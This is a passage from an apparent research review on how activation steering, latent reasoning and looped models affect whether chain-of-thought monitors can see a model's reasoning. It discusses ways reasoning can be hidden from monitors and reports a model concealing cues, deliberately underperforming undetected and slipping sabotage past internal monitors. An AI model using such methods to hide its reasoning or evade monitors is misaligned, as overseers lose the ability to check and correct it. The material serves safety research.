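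Adding the vector also takes almost no computation. Each layer ends by adding its result to the activation, and under Redwood's definition the gate that does this can add the constant αv in the same step, so the steered model is in effect the same network with a few constants changed. Even if steering needed an extra step in each of Llama's 32 layers, it would add 32 steps to 2,400, or 1.3%.

A constant vector can therefore only select a computation that already fits into one forward pass. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the layers can hold, no such vector will let the model solve it without writing, unless the model guesses or recalls a memorised answer.

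This limit is sound but loose. Retraining all 8 billion of Llama's weights would also leave its depth unchanged, yet retraining can greatly increase what a model does in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains models to fold several steps of a chain of thought into a single pass, which doesn't raise NLS depth. A steering vector differs from retraining mainly because it sets 4,096 numbers at a layer instead of billions. Even so few can be enough when the model already has the skill. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, one vector per layer produced almost the whole gain of retraining, though the model wrote out its steps.

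There is also no reason to think that school arithmetic comes close to the limit. The pens problem needs three dependent operations, and Llama has about 2,400 elementary steps to do them in. Limited depth therefore can't explain why the model scored only 24.5% when it answered directly, and it doesn't rule out a vector that would raise the score without written reasoning. It is doubtful that steering has done this, because the steered models wrote out their steps.

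A more informative test would vary the number of operations in a chain where each depends on the one before. Researchers could give a model problems with two, four, eight or sixteen such operations, allow only the final answer, and compare the steered model with one retrained on the same task. If a constant steering vector only selects existing computations, it should help most at lengths where the unsteered model sometimes succeeds, and should fail at lengths where the retrained model fails.

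### Steering that lengthens the computation

The limit no longer holds if the software computes the vector from the question and feeds it back into an earlier layer. Suppose the software takes the activation after layer 24 as Llama reads a problem, computes a vector from it, and adds that vector after layer 8 on a second reading. The longest path now runs through 24 layers on each reading, or 48 in total. Each further round adds 16, so after ten rounds the path is 192 layers long, six times the original, without the model writing anything. The vector is also richer than a written token, which is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000. It has 4,096 numbers and could carry several intermediate results at once.

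Redwood makes the same distinction. It accepts a system in which an AI writes code that finds a steering vector, because the reasoning passes through readable text. It would not accept a design that makes the vector directly from final-layer activations.

The trained guides that Maraia and colleagues built for syllogisms compute their vectors from the question. A second reading adds substantial depth only when the software reads from a higher layer than it writes to. If each prediction goes back in at the layer it came from, the depth grows only by the guide's few steps. An operator can tell which case applies from the configuration, without running the model.

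Some systems use the question only to decide whether or how strongly to steer. Dong and colleagues' classifier switches steering on or off, and the SAE method of He and colleagues varies the strength slightly with the value of one feature. Such a signal can't carry a worked-out result, however long its path. Depth measures the length of a path, not how much information passes along it, so it can mislead in ordinary models too. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation adds 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 steps to the total depth, although each step handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard that result as a flaw in their definition of depth.

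Repeated optimisation of hidden states is a clearer exception. Software runs the model, measures how far its output or activations are from a target, works backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to find a better hidden state, and runs the model again. Each round brings information from the upper layers back to the lower ones. If a backward pass takes about as many steps as a forward pass, 20 rounds and a final forward pass add up to a path about 41 passes long. Sheffield and colleagues count backpropagation during an answer towards a system's depth. Their examples update weights, but the same reasoning covers activations. Wang, Ma and Xu optimise hidden states to get a model to write a chain of thought. If the method were used to improve a direct answer instead, the optimisation could carry out reasoning that the text would otherwise have shown.

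### Scores that understate the model

A constant vector can also greatly improve a model's direct answers without breaking the limit, if the model was performing below its ability. Such underperformance makes it hard to measure no-CoT capability, the difficulty of the problems a model can solve when it writes no reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer at once may not use its full ability. Researchers can train it on similar problems to bring that ability out, but heavy training may teach it new skills and make the score too high.

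Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems without writing out its reasoning, and 60% when a steering vector makes it attend to the problem instead of guessing a likely number. The model would already have had the ability to solve the additional problems, so the 30% score would have underestimated how much reasoning it could do without writing. An operator who plans to steer a model should therefore measure its no-CoT capability with the vector switched on.

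### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Current models can do much more in one pass than the small models used in most steering experiments. The most striking example is GPT-6 Astra, which can solve 40-minute mathematics problems this way. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the causes of such gains found that no-CoT reasoning improves with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after its first stage of training) and with some architectural changes.

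Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

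The link probably exists because people often write down results without the working. In a sentence such as "after the library took 15 pens from the 7 boxes of 12, 69 were left", the writer doesn't show the multiplication. A model can predict "69" with confidence only if it does both calculations in one pass. Training that rewards better prediction therefore also rewards unwritten reasoning, even if no one intends it to.

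In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models. According to the post, architectural changes can add to the effect, and Astra, reportedly a looped model, may be an example. draganover describes better perplexity as reliably causing more unwritten reasoning, which is a slightly stronger claim than a correlation supports. Models with lower perplexity have usually also had more parameters, more data and better designs, any of which could explain part of the effect. This matters less for forecasting, since developers tend to improve all of them together.

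OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores for their pretrained models. In the post, draganover asks every leading developer to publish how these scores relate to the length of the tasks its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. An outsider could then use a new model's score to estimate how much it can do in one pass before anyone has tested it. The estimate would need checking if the architecture changed.

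OpenAI's study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape or censor its written reasoning on demand. A developer could therefore end up with a model that needs to write less and has more control over what it does write. Both measures describe only what a model can do, though, and a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out every step.

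### How much steering could hide

The 13 extra logic puzzles that Llama-3.1-8B solved with a constant vector are the clearest sign that such a vector can increase its unwritten reasoning. The same kind of vector could hide far more reasoning in a model like Astra, even without adding any ability. If it made the model answer directly where it would otherwise have written out its steps, a monitor could be unable to see the reasoning behind problems that take a strong student 40 minutes. A prompt that forbids written steps could have the same effect, but the prompt would appear in the transcript.

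The growth in this hidden capacity doesn't come mainly from deeper models. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Combined with the usual growth in computing power, this means depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000. If no-CoT capability grows faster than depth, as the results on perplexity suggest it can, models must be getting more done in each pass, and an unchanged depth is poor evidence that the amount of hidden reasoning hasn't changed.

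A model's limited depth still offers some protection against the longest plans. Sheffield and colleagues expect that setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, for example, would take many reasoning steps that depend on earlier ones. If the steering vector is constant and the model is an ordinary transformer, the model should have to write out at least some of that reasoning.

An agent can get around part of this limit by using its surroundings as working memory. If it copies a file and then lists the folder, it can see from the output that the copy is done, and it may be able to choose each next action in one pass. A monitor can read the commands and their results, but they record only what the agent did, not the plan that connected its actions. The more a model can decide in a single pass, the fewer such actions it needs, which leaves a monitor with less evidence for working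 out the plan.

OpenAI studied the trade-off of using a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger one. The smaller model is likely to be less capable without a written chain of thought, so it has to do more of its reasoning in text.

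## Models trained to reason in hidden states

Developers can also train a model to carry out in its hidden states the steps it would otherwise write, which is called latent reasoning. The resulting transcript can look just like a steered model's, because both methods can produce a correct answer with little or no written working. But latent reasoning can hide much more than a constant steering vector can, and it is harder for an overseer to undo.

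### Feeding a hidden state back in

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard example. Where an ordinary model would turn its top-layer activation into a token, a Coconut model feeds the activation itself back in at the bottom. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as

h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

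Here x is the question, F is one pass through the layers, and h_t is the resulting activation at the last position, called a latent thought. The function g either leaves h_t unchanged or applies a small learned change, and the result becomes the next input. After a set number of latent thoughts, the model resumes producing tokens.

Training replaces written steps with latent thoughts a few at a time. For the problem about the pens, the model would first learn to write all three sums. Latent thoughts would then replace "7 × 12 = 84", and eventually the other two sums as well. A later method, CODI, trains one model to answer both with written steps and with latent thoughts, and trains its activations in the latent mode to be closer to those in the written mode.

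A version of Llama-3.1-8B with five latent thoughts makes six forward passes before its first answer token. The longest path of computation without readable text therefore runs through 192 layers (6 × 32), compared with 32 in the ordinary model.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model gets its extra depth within a single token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe it as

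output = head(M(M(…M(embed(x))…))), with M applied T times

M is a stack of L layers that uses the same weights on every pass. When the whole stack runs T times, the effective depth is L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192.

Ouro then produces a token that people can read, and the unread path starts again from zero. A Coconut model can instead keep adding latent thoughts, each of which lengthens the unread path by another full pass. A looped model can also write an ordinary chain of thought. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Ouro wrote an average of about 3,500 tokens per problem.

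### Four differences from a steering vector

The table compares these designs with the simplest kind of steering, which adds the same vector for every question.

| | Constant steering vector | Coconut or CODI | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | No | Yes, in training | Yes, in training |
| Can the added states hold results for this question? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long is the unread path? | One pass | One pass per latent thought, plus one | One pass, with the layers repeated |
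| Can an operator switch it off? | Yes, with α = 0 | Only roughly | Only by running fewer loops |

The last row matters to an auditor because setting α to zero restores exactly the model that existed before steering. Removing the latent thoughts from a Coconut model leaves weights that were trained with them, so a drop in accuracy may come partly from the unfamiliar input. Running a looped model with fewer loops has the same drawback. Wang and colleagues left out Ouro at two loops because it repeated itself too often on hard tasks.

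Developers can make a better comparison possible by training one model to answer both with and without latent thoughts. One CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B can answer directly, after written steps or after six latent thoughts, depending on a control token in its prompt. On GSM8K it scores 36.7% with direct answers, 41.6% with latent thoughts and 42.1% with written steps. All three modes use the same weights, so the latent thoughts account for a gain of about five points.

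### Whether anyone can read the thoughts

Besides probes, researchers have two main tools for examining a latent thought. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation to find which tokens the model would predict from it. Patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether the output changes.

In the CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B, on problems with two intermediate results, the logit lens decodes one result from the third latent thought and the other from the fifth. Patching supports this, since replacing a thought with one from another problem lowers accuracy only when the intermediate results differ. An investigator could therefore recover intermediate results such as "84" and "69" from such a model. But all the problems came from 20 templates, and the model had learned to reason in writing at the same time, which probably kept its latent thoughts close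 to words.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether such patterns also appear in models that don't reason this way. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on arithmetic and on puzzles that require following a chain of statements through a network. One control went through the same staged training as Coconut but received fixed, learned tokens instead of the activations fed back. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages.

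In earlier work, Coconut seemed to search the network level by level, giving more probability after each thought to the points that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control without feedback, while the control with mixed-up stages showed the reverse. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results could be read with the logit lens more often in the control without feedback than in CODI. The patterns are real, but they don't show that feeding activations back produced them.

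They then removed the thoughts when the models answered.

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the puzzles, Coconut performed almost as well without its thoughts. Someone reading them would have found what looked like a careful search and could easily have mistaken it for the reason behind the answer. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI both performed much worse without their thoughts.

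The model with mixed-up stages did better on arithmetic when its thoughts were gone, which might suggest that it ignored them. Patching showed otherwise. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second. They scored the effect as

effect = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched)

Each KL term measures how far the output is from the first run's output. If patching cuts the distance from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts at once restored the first run's output better than copying parts of the prompt did, in this model as well as in Coconut and CODI. The thoughts influenced the answer when they were present, even though the model did not need them. On the puzzles, copying the thoughts did not restore the first run's output.

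The influence within each thought was also uneven, often concentrated in a few directions. Thoughts with little influence barely changed from one step to the next. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are hidden computation, not a hidden explanation. A decoder that turns them into sensible words would still need support from a control model and an intervention.

Looped models raise the same problem. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a very small one on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop reached an AUROC of 1.0 (perfect separation, where 0.5 is chance), but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. The probes could therefore succeed without using anything the loops had computed. A monitor built on them could work well in this test and still miss any misconduct that came from the model's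 own computation.

### Latent thoughts that acted like a steering vector

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) found latent thoughts that the model needed but that carried no reasoning about the problem. They studied visual latent reasoning, in which developers render a written solution as an image, compress the image into a short series of vectors, and train a model to produce similar vectors from the question before it answers.

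Wei and colleagues tested two systems trained to reason in hidden states. Render-of-Thought (RoT) produces vectors that can take any values, while DLR-SFT selects from a fixed set of codes. The table gives accuracy after each change.

| Change to the latent thoughts | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| Replaced by a constant | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
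| Replaced by random values of the same size | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Removed | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Wei and colleagues found that RoT's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when they removed its vectors, but stayed at 0.43 when they replaced the vectors with a constant that held no results for any particular problem. The model therefore did not reason in the vectors, although the removal test alone would have looked like strong evidence that it did. The vectors put the model into a state in which it could answer, and it took everything specific to the problem from the question itself. A constant steering vector works in much the same way, except that RoT's weights had come to depend on its vectors.

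A log of these vectors would be almost useless for oversight. An investigator could swap the vectors from two problems without changing either answer, and a decoder recovered no chain of thought from them.

In DLR-SFT, by contrast, intermediate reasoning could be recovered from the codes, but the model largely ignored them when it answered. Hiding the question from the answering step cut accuracy to 0.01, while removing the codes lowered it by only two points. The codes were therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its answers.

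Wei and colleagues' own method trains the model to avoid both faults. A separate reader has to produce the answer from the latent vectors without seeing the question, so the vectors must carry the information. A text decoder also has to recover the written solution from them. A model trained this way scored 63.8% on a version of GSM8K, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of vectors. Developers can therefore make latent reasoning both more readable and more accurate, at least on school mathematics, but only by training for it.

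### Steering that stops working

Steering can also fail on a latent reasoner even when it works on the written version. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same puzzles, one that wrote its steps and one that used five latent thoughts. They tried to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the output by adding a vector at layer 16.

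For sentiment, steering succeeded in 46% of cases with written reasoning and 3% with latent reasoning. For politics the rates were 14% and 4%, and for truthfulness 24.5% and 6.5%. The vector moved the activations slightly further with latent reasoning, so a smaller shift doesn't explain the lower success rates. Probes could still detect the relevant property in the latent thoughts.

Huang and Qi think the effect is lost when the model switches from latent thoughts to words. They compared the change in next-token probabilities at that point with the usual change between reasoning steps. The two were about the same size with written reasoning, but with latent reasoning the change at the switch was 15 to 24 times as large as the usual change.

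The gap was smaller in Llama-2-7B, where steering for truthfulness succeeded in 56% of cases with written reasoning and 36% with latent reasoning. The versions compared also had different weights and had trained on logic puzzles, not opinions. The experiment therefore can't show that latent reasoning in general resists steering.

An auditor might check a latent reasoner by pushing its activations along a direction linked to deception and watching whether its behaviour changes. This check is less reliable when nothing changes, because the direction may be irrelevant or the effect of the push may have been lost when the model switched from hidden states to words.

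### How well monitors do on looped models

Looped models still write a chain of thought, so researchers can test it with an ordinary monitor. Wang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with eight sets of questions. In five, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition the model should take into account. The monitor had to tell from the chain of thought whether the model had relied on this cue. Some prompts also told the model to hide the cue.

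Ouro can run with different numbers of loops on the same weights, so comparisons between loop counts are unusually clean. When the prompt told Ouro-1.4B to conceal the cue, going from four loops to eight cut the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not fall consistently on the other five sets.

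In one logic problem, the model with four loops repeatedly referred to the user's guess and wrote about "how to arrive at it without relying on their guess". With six loops it treated the guess as a check on its work, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

Shorter text doesn't explain the drop in the monitorability score, because the eight-loop model wrote about as much as before. Lower accuracy doesn't explain it either. But the score, a corrected catch rate like the one Guan and colleagues use, leaves out false alarms. It may also count some honest reasoning as a miss, such as when a deeper model solves a problem itself, only checks the guess, and accurately says so.

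Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six models that don't loop. When told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, near the top of the others' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in training, size and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping, but it does show that a looping model can be about as easy to monitor as its peers. The Ouro result suggests that more loops can make concealment easier on some tasks, at least when the model is told to conceal something.

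### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

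Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. His position drew extra attention because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he co-authored the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

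Astra's abilities were less disputed. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the problem length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One reader objected that the upper limit assumes Astra would fail on every longer problem, and preferred to say only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes.

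Questions that chain several facts together gave similar results. In one, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Answering immediately, Astra was right in all 20 attempts and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital furthest down the Danube, Astra was right in 70% of attempts and Sol in none. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

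When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

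The cause of the decline is unsettled. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Outsiders can't check this, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. OpenAI's later study of the model lifecycle found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, so architecture may have contributed.

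Pachocki's factor of two is only partly reassuring. It rules out the extreme case, in which a model loops hundreds of times before each token. But the comparison is with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Modest increases in depth may also matter. Open models with 1.3 times as many layers have been able to solve problems roughly twice as long without writing out their reasoning. If that rough relationship held, twice the depth would allow problems about six times as long. Repeated layers probably add less than new ones, so the effect of looping could be much smaller.

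The most useful missing experiment would be to run Astra, or a similar model, with fewer loops and give its output to the same monitor. The Ouro experiments come closest, but they used models far smaller than Astra. OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo points out, it has not defined that limit.

### Which losses carry over to steering

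If a steering vector makes a model answer directly instead of writing out its steps, a monitor loses the same text it would lose if the model had been trained to reason in hidden states.

A Coconut model can store an intermediate result in one latent thought, use it in the next and continue for as many thoughts as its developers allow. Steering an ordinary model with a constant vector doesn't give it this hidden working memory. Software that feeds a vector from the upper layers back into lower ones can provide it, much as Coconut does, so an overseer should treat its use as latent reasoning even if the operator calls it steering.

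An operator who steers a model can also compare it with the same model unsteered. They lose this baseline only if they train the effect of steering into the weights, as Lu and colleagues did, and then discard the original model.

Hidden states are hard to interpret both in steered models and in models trained to reason in them. A probe may find "84" in a steered model's activations even if the model never used it. Swapping hidden states or replacing them with a constant would also help test whether a steered model uses what they contain. For example, researchers could replace the vectors that Maraia and colleagues compute for each syllogism with their average over many syllogisms. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would not have needed any information in those vectors about the particular argument.

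An operator who steers a looped model faces both kinds of loss. Software that adds αv after layer 10 of Ouro-2.6B will add it four times for each token, once per loop, unless someone restricts it to a single loop. A log that records only the layer and the strength would not be enough to reproduce the run.

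## Whether the remaining text shows why the model answered

When a steered model writes out its reasoning, readers still have plenty to check, but the transcript doesn't show one cause of the answer, the steering vector. The written steps may have led to the answer, or they may justify an answer that the vector had already made more likely. Readers often can't tell which from the text alone, so researchers change something inside the model and observe what happens to the text and the answer.

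### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations before it wrote any reasoning. They used five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion fits a few premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

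The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon for 500 training questions and computed

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and μ_no is the average for those it answered "no". To predict the answer to a new question, the paper measured how closely the question's activation pointed along w. It also took 50 correct transcripts for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a subtly wrong version, and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives the range across the five models.

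| Task | AUROC of the prediction | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

On anachronisms, the activations at the colon predicted nearly every answer, and the models hardly needed their reasoning. Yet they usually followed a wrong argument when the researchers supplied one, so a model can have an answer ready and still change it because of the text. Prediction was weakest on logic, where written steps improved accuracy most, probably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

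To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added αw at every token it generated, pushing towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, because a strong push in any direction can make a model guess, which changes about half its yes-or-no answers. With the random vectors, the share of changed answers did level off near half. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

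Steering changed few answers compared with the control on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. This was true even for anachronisms, where the answer was still predictable in advance. This model may depend more on what it writes, so the results for chat models may not apply to it.

### What the model writes in support of a steered answer

When steering produced a wrong answer, a judge model checked whether the written reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from it. For one sample of 200 transcripts, the counts were:

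| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All statements true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false statement | 47 | 108 |

The judge gave the same label on a second run 81.5% of the time, so the counts are approximate.

In one transcript, the model was steered towards "yes" when judging whether "telling on people" is appropriate. It equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and concluded that it was fine. This conclusion followed from a false statement. In another transcript, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible, which did not follow.

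A careful reader who knows nothing about the subject could still find the fault in the 148 transcripts where the conclusion doesn't follow. In the other 47 faulty transcripts, the reader has to know that a premise is false. But all of these answers were wrong. If a vector pushes a model towards an answer that happens to be right, the model can support it with true statements and a valid argument, and a reader will have no error to find.

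Some of the changed answers may have little to do with the reasoning. Cox and colleagues kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote its final answer, which could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". That would explain why some models reasoned correctly and then contradicted themselves. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would show how often the vector changed the answer directly.

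*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three model families. Steering the models along a direction representing whether an answer option is correct made them invent reasoning for that option. After-the-fact reasoning was less common on mathematics problems that need step-by-step work, so a written calculation is probably better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a written opinion.

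### Long text without sound reasoning

He and colleagues also ran their steering experiment in reverse. They let Qwen3-4B reason step by step but weakened the 25 features they had most strongly linked to reasoning:

h' = h − β(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₂₅d₂₅)

Each z is the positive value of one feature, d is that feature's direction in the model's activation space, and β sets the strength. The researchers did this at layer 29 while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, and they tuned the strength separately for each dataset. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

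| Test | CoT | CoT, features suppressed | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% (421) | 12.1% (479) | 34.5% (32) |
| Logic puzzles from BBH | 98.8% (458) | 62.8% (401) | 83.2% (13) |
| GPQA | 18.8% (510) | 21.7% (476) | 32.8% (8) |

On GSM8K, the model wrote slightly more than before and got about a fifth as many problems right. On both GSM8K and the logic puzzles, it did worse after writing hundreds of tokens than when it answered directly. Anyone who used the length of the text as a sign that the model was reasoning would have missed the failure.

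The drop on GSM8K may be somewhat exaggerated. Outputs averaged 479 tokens and the limit was likely 512, so many were probably cut off before they reached an answer. The logic puzzles are better evidence, because accuracy still fell by 36 points even though the model had more room and its suppressed outputs were shorter than usual. Subtracting 25 features at every token might also have damaged the model in ways unrelated to reasoning. Suppressing 25 unrelated features by the same amount would help rule this out.

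Even in an unmodified model, much of the written reasoning may have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each written step contributed to the final prediction. It found that only a small subset of the steps drove the prediction, and it calls the others decorative.

### Control over the first few words

A model that can shape its written reasoning on demand could also use that ability to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability, called chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, in 13 reasoning models. The tests use more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words.

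The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, and telling models that someone was monitoring them also helped slightly. Longer reasoning reduced compliance, and reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's score to less than a tenth. However, OpenAI's later study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability.

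OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring, but warned that following a formatting instruction is only a proxy for hiding misconduct. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) then found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that much of the failure happens at the first word. Without any instruction about its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability as the opening token. Instructions that called for a different opening, such as writing in capitals, made suitable openings more likely but lowered the probability of "Okay" only to 99.40%.

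The researchers tried two remedies. They wrote the first few tokens of a compliant text for the model, and even one token helped substantially. They also banned "Okay" and "Alright" as openings and let the model choose another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ban raised average compliance from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B. When the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning, the scores reached 0.490 and 0.374.

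Most of the improvement came in tasks that add something to the text or change its style. Supplying an opening did little to help models leave out a specified word, which is closer to what a model would do to conceal something. Across 12 models, those that were better at leaving out a word also tended to reveal less of their method on physics problems (a rank correlation of −0.55). Those that were better at adding text or changing style tended to reveal more (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74). Van Deventer and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because the models were few and the scores noisy.

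Neither study steered a model, so the implications for steering are inferences. A vector applied at the first token acts where these models lose control of their format. He and colleagues' feature, for example, made "Let" the most likely opening in a chat model. A vector that made "Okay" less likely in a reasoning model would probably work much like the ban and make the style of its reasoning easier to control. It would probably do less to help the model leave things out. A controllability score from the unsteered model might therefore be too low for the steered one, so an operator should measure controllability with the vector switched on.

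The stereotyped openings could also help an overseer. Without special instructions, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Qwen3-32B's chains of thought should begin with anything other than "Okay" or "Alright". With the instructions in this study, about 1 in 600 do. An overseer could easily check the first word and, if it was unusual, ask whether someone had steered the model or written its opening. A usual first word would not rule out either.

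### Steering a model to admit what influenced it

Some researchers use steering to make written reasoning more honest. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* found directions in the middle and later layers that partly separate faithful reasoning, which discloses what determined the answer, from unfaithful reasoning. Steering along these directions restored monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%.

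Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip about the grader, to multiple-choice questions. Their main vector was the average activation in transcripts that mentioned the cue minus the average in those that didn't. They scored its effect as

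Δ = (n_gained − n_lost) / n

Here n_gained is the number of transcripts that mention the cue only with steering, n_lost is the number that mention it only without steering, and n is the total. If steering adds a mention in 20 of 100 transcripts and removes one from 14, Δ is 0.06. If only the gains were counted, a vector that just scrambles the text would look useful.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Δ was 0.26 on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), 0.10 on BBH and 0.06 on GPQA. Where steering worked, a vector built with one cue or dataset did about as well on another, and so did a vector trained on a general resolution to consider the hints in a problem. Accuracy fell by up to 7 points.

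When Gemma-3 12B chose the cued answer on MMLU, steering reduced the share of responses that didn't mention the cue from 31% to 5%. The model chose the cued answer about as often with steering (35% of cases) as without it (32%), so greater reliance on the cue probably doesn't explain why it mentioned the cue more often.

In transcripts that mentioned the cue, the model chose the cued answer a little over a third of the time, both before and after steering, so a mention remained weak evidence that the model had followed the cue. In transcripts that did not mention the cue, the share with the cued answer fell from about 26% to 16% after steering. When a transcript did not mention the cue, a reader therefore had more reason to think the model had not followed it, although the 16% rests on only two or three transcripts.

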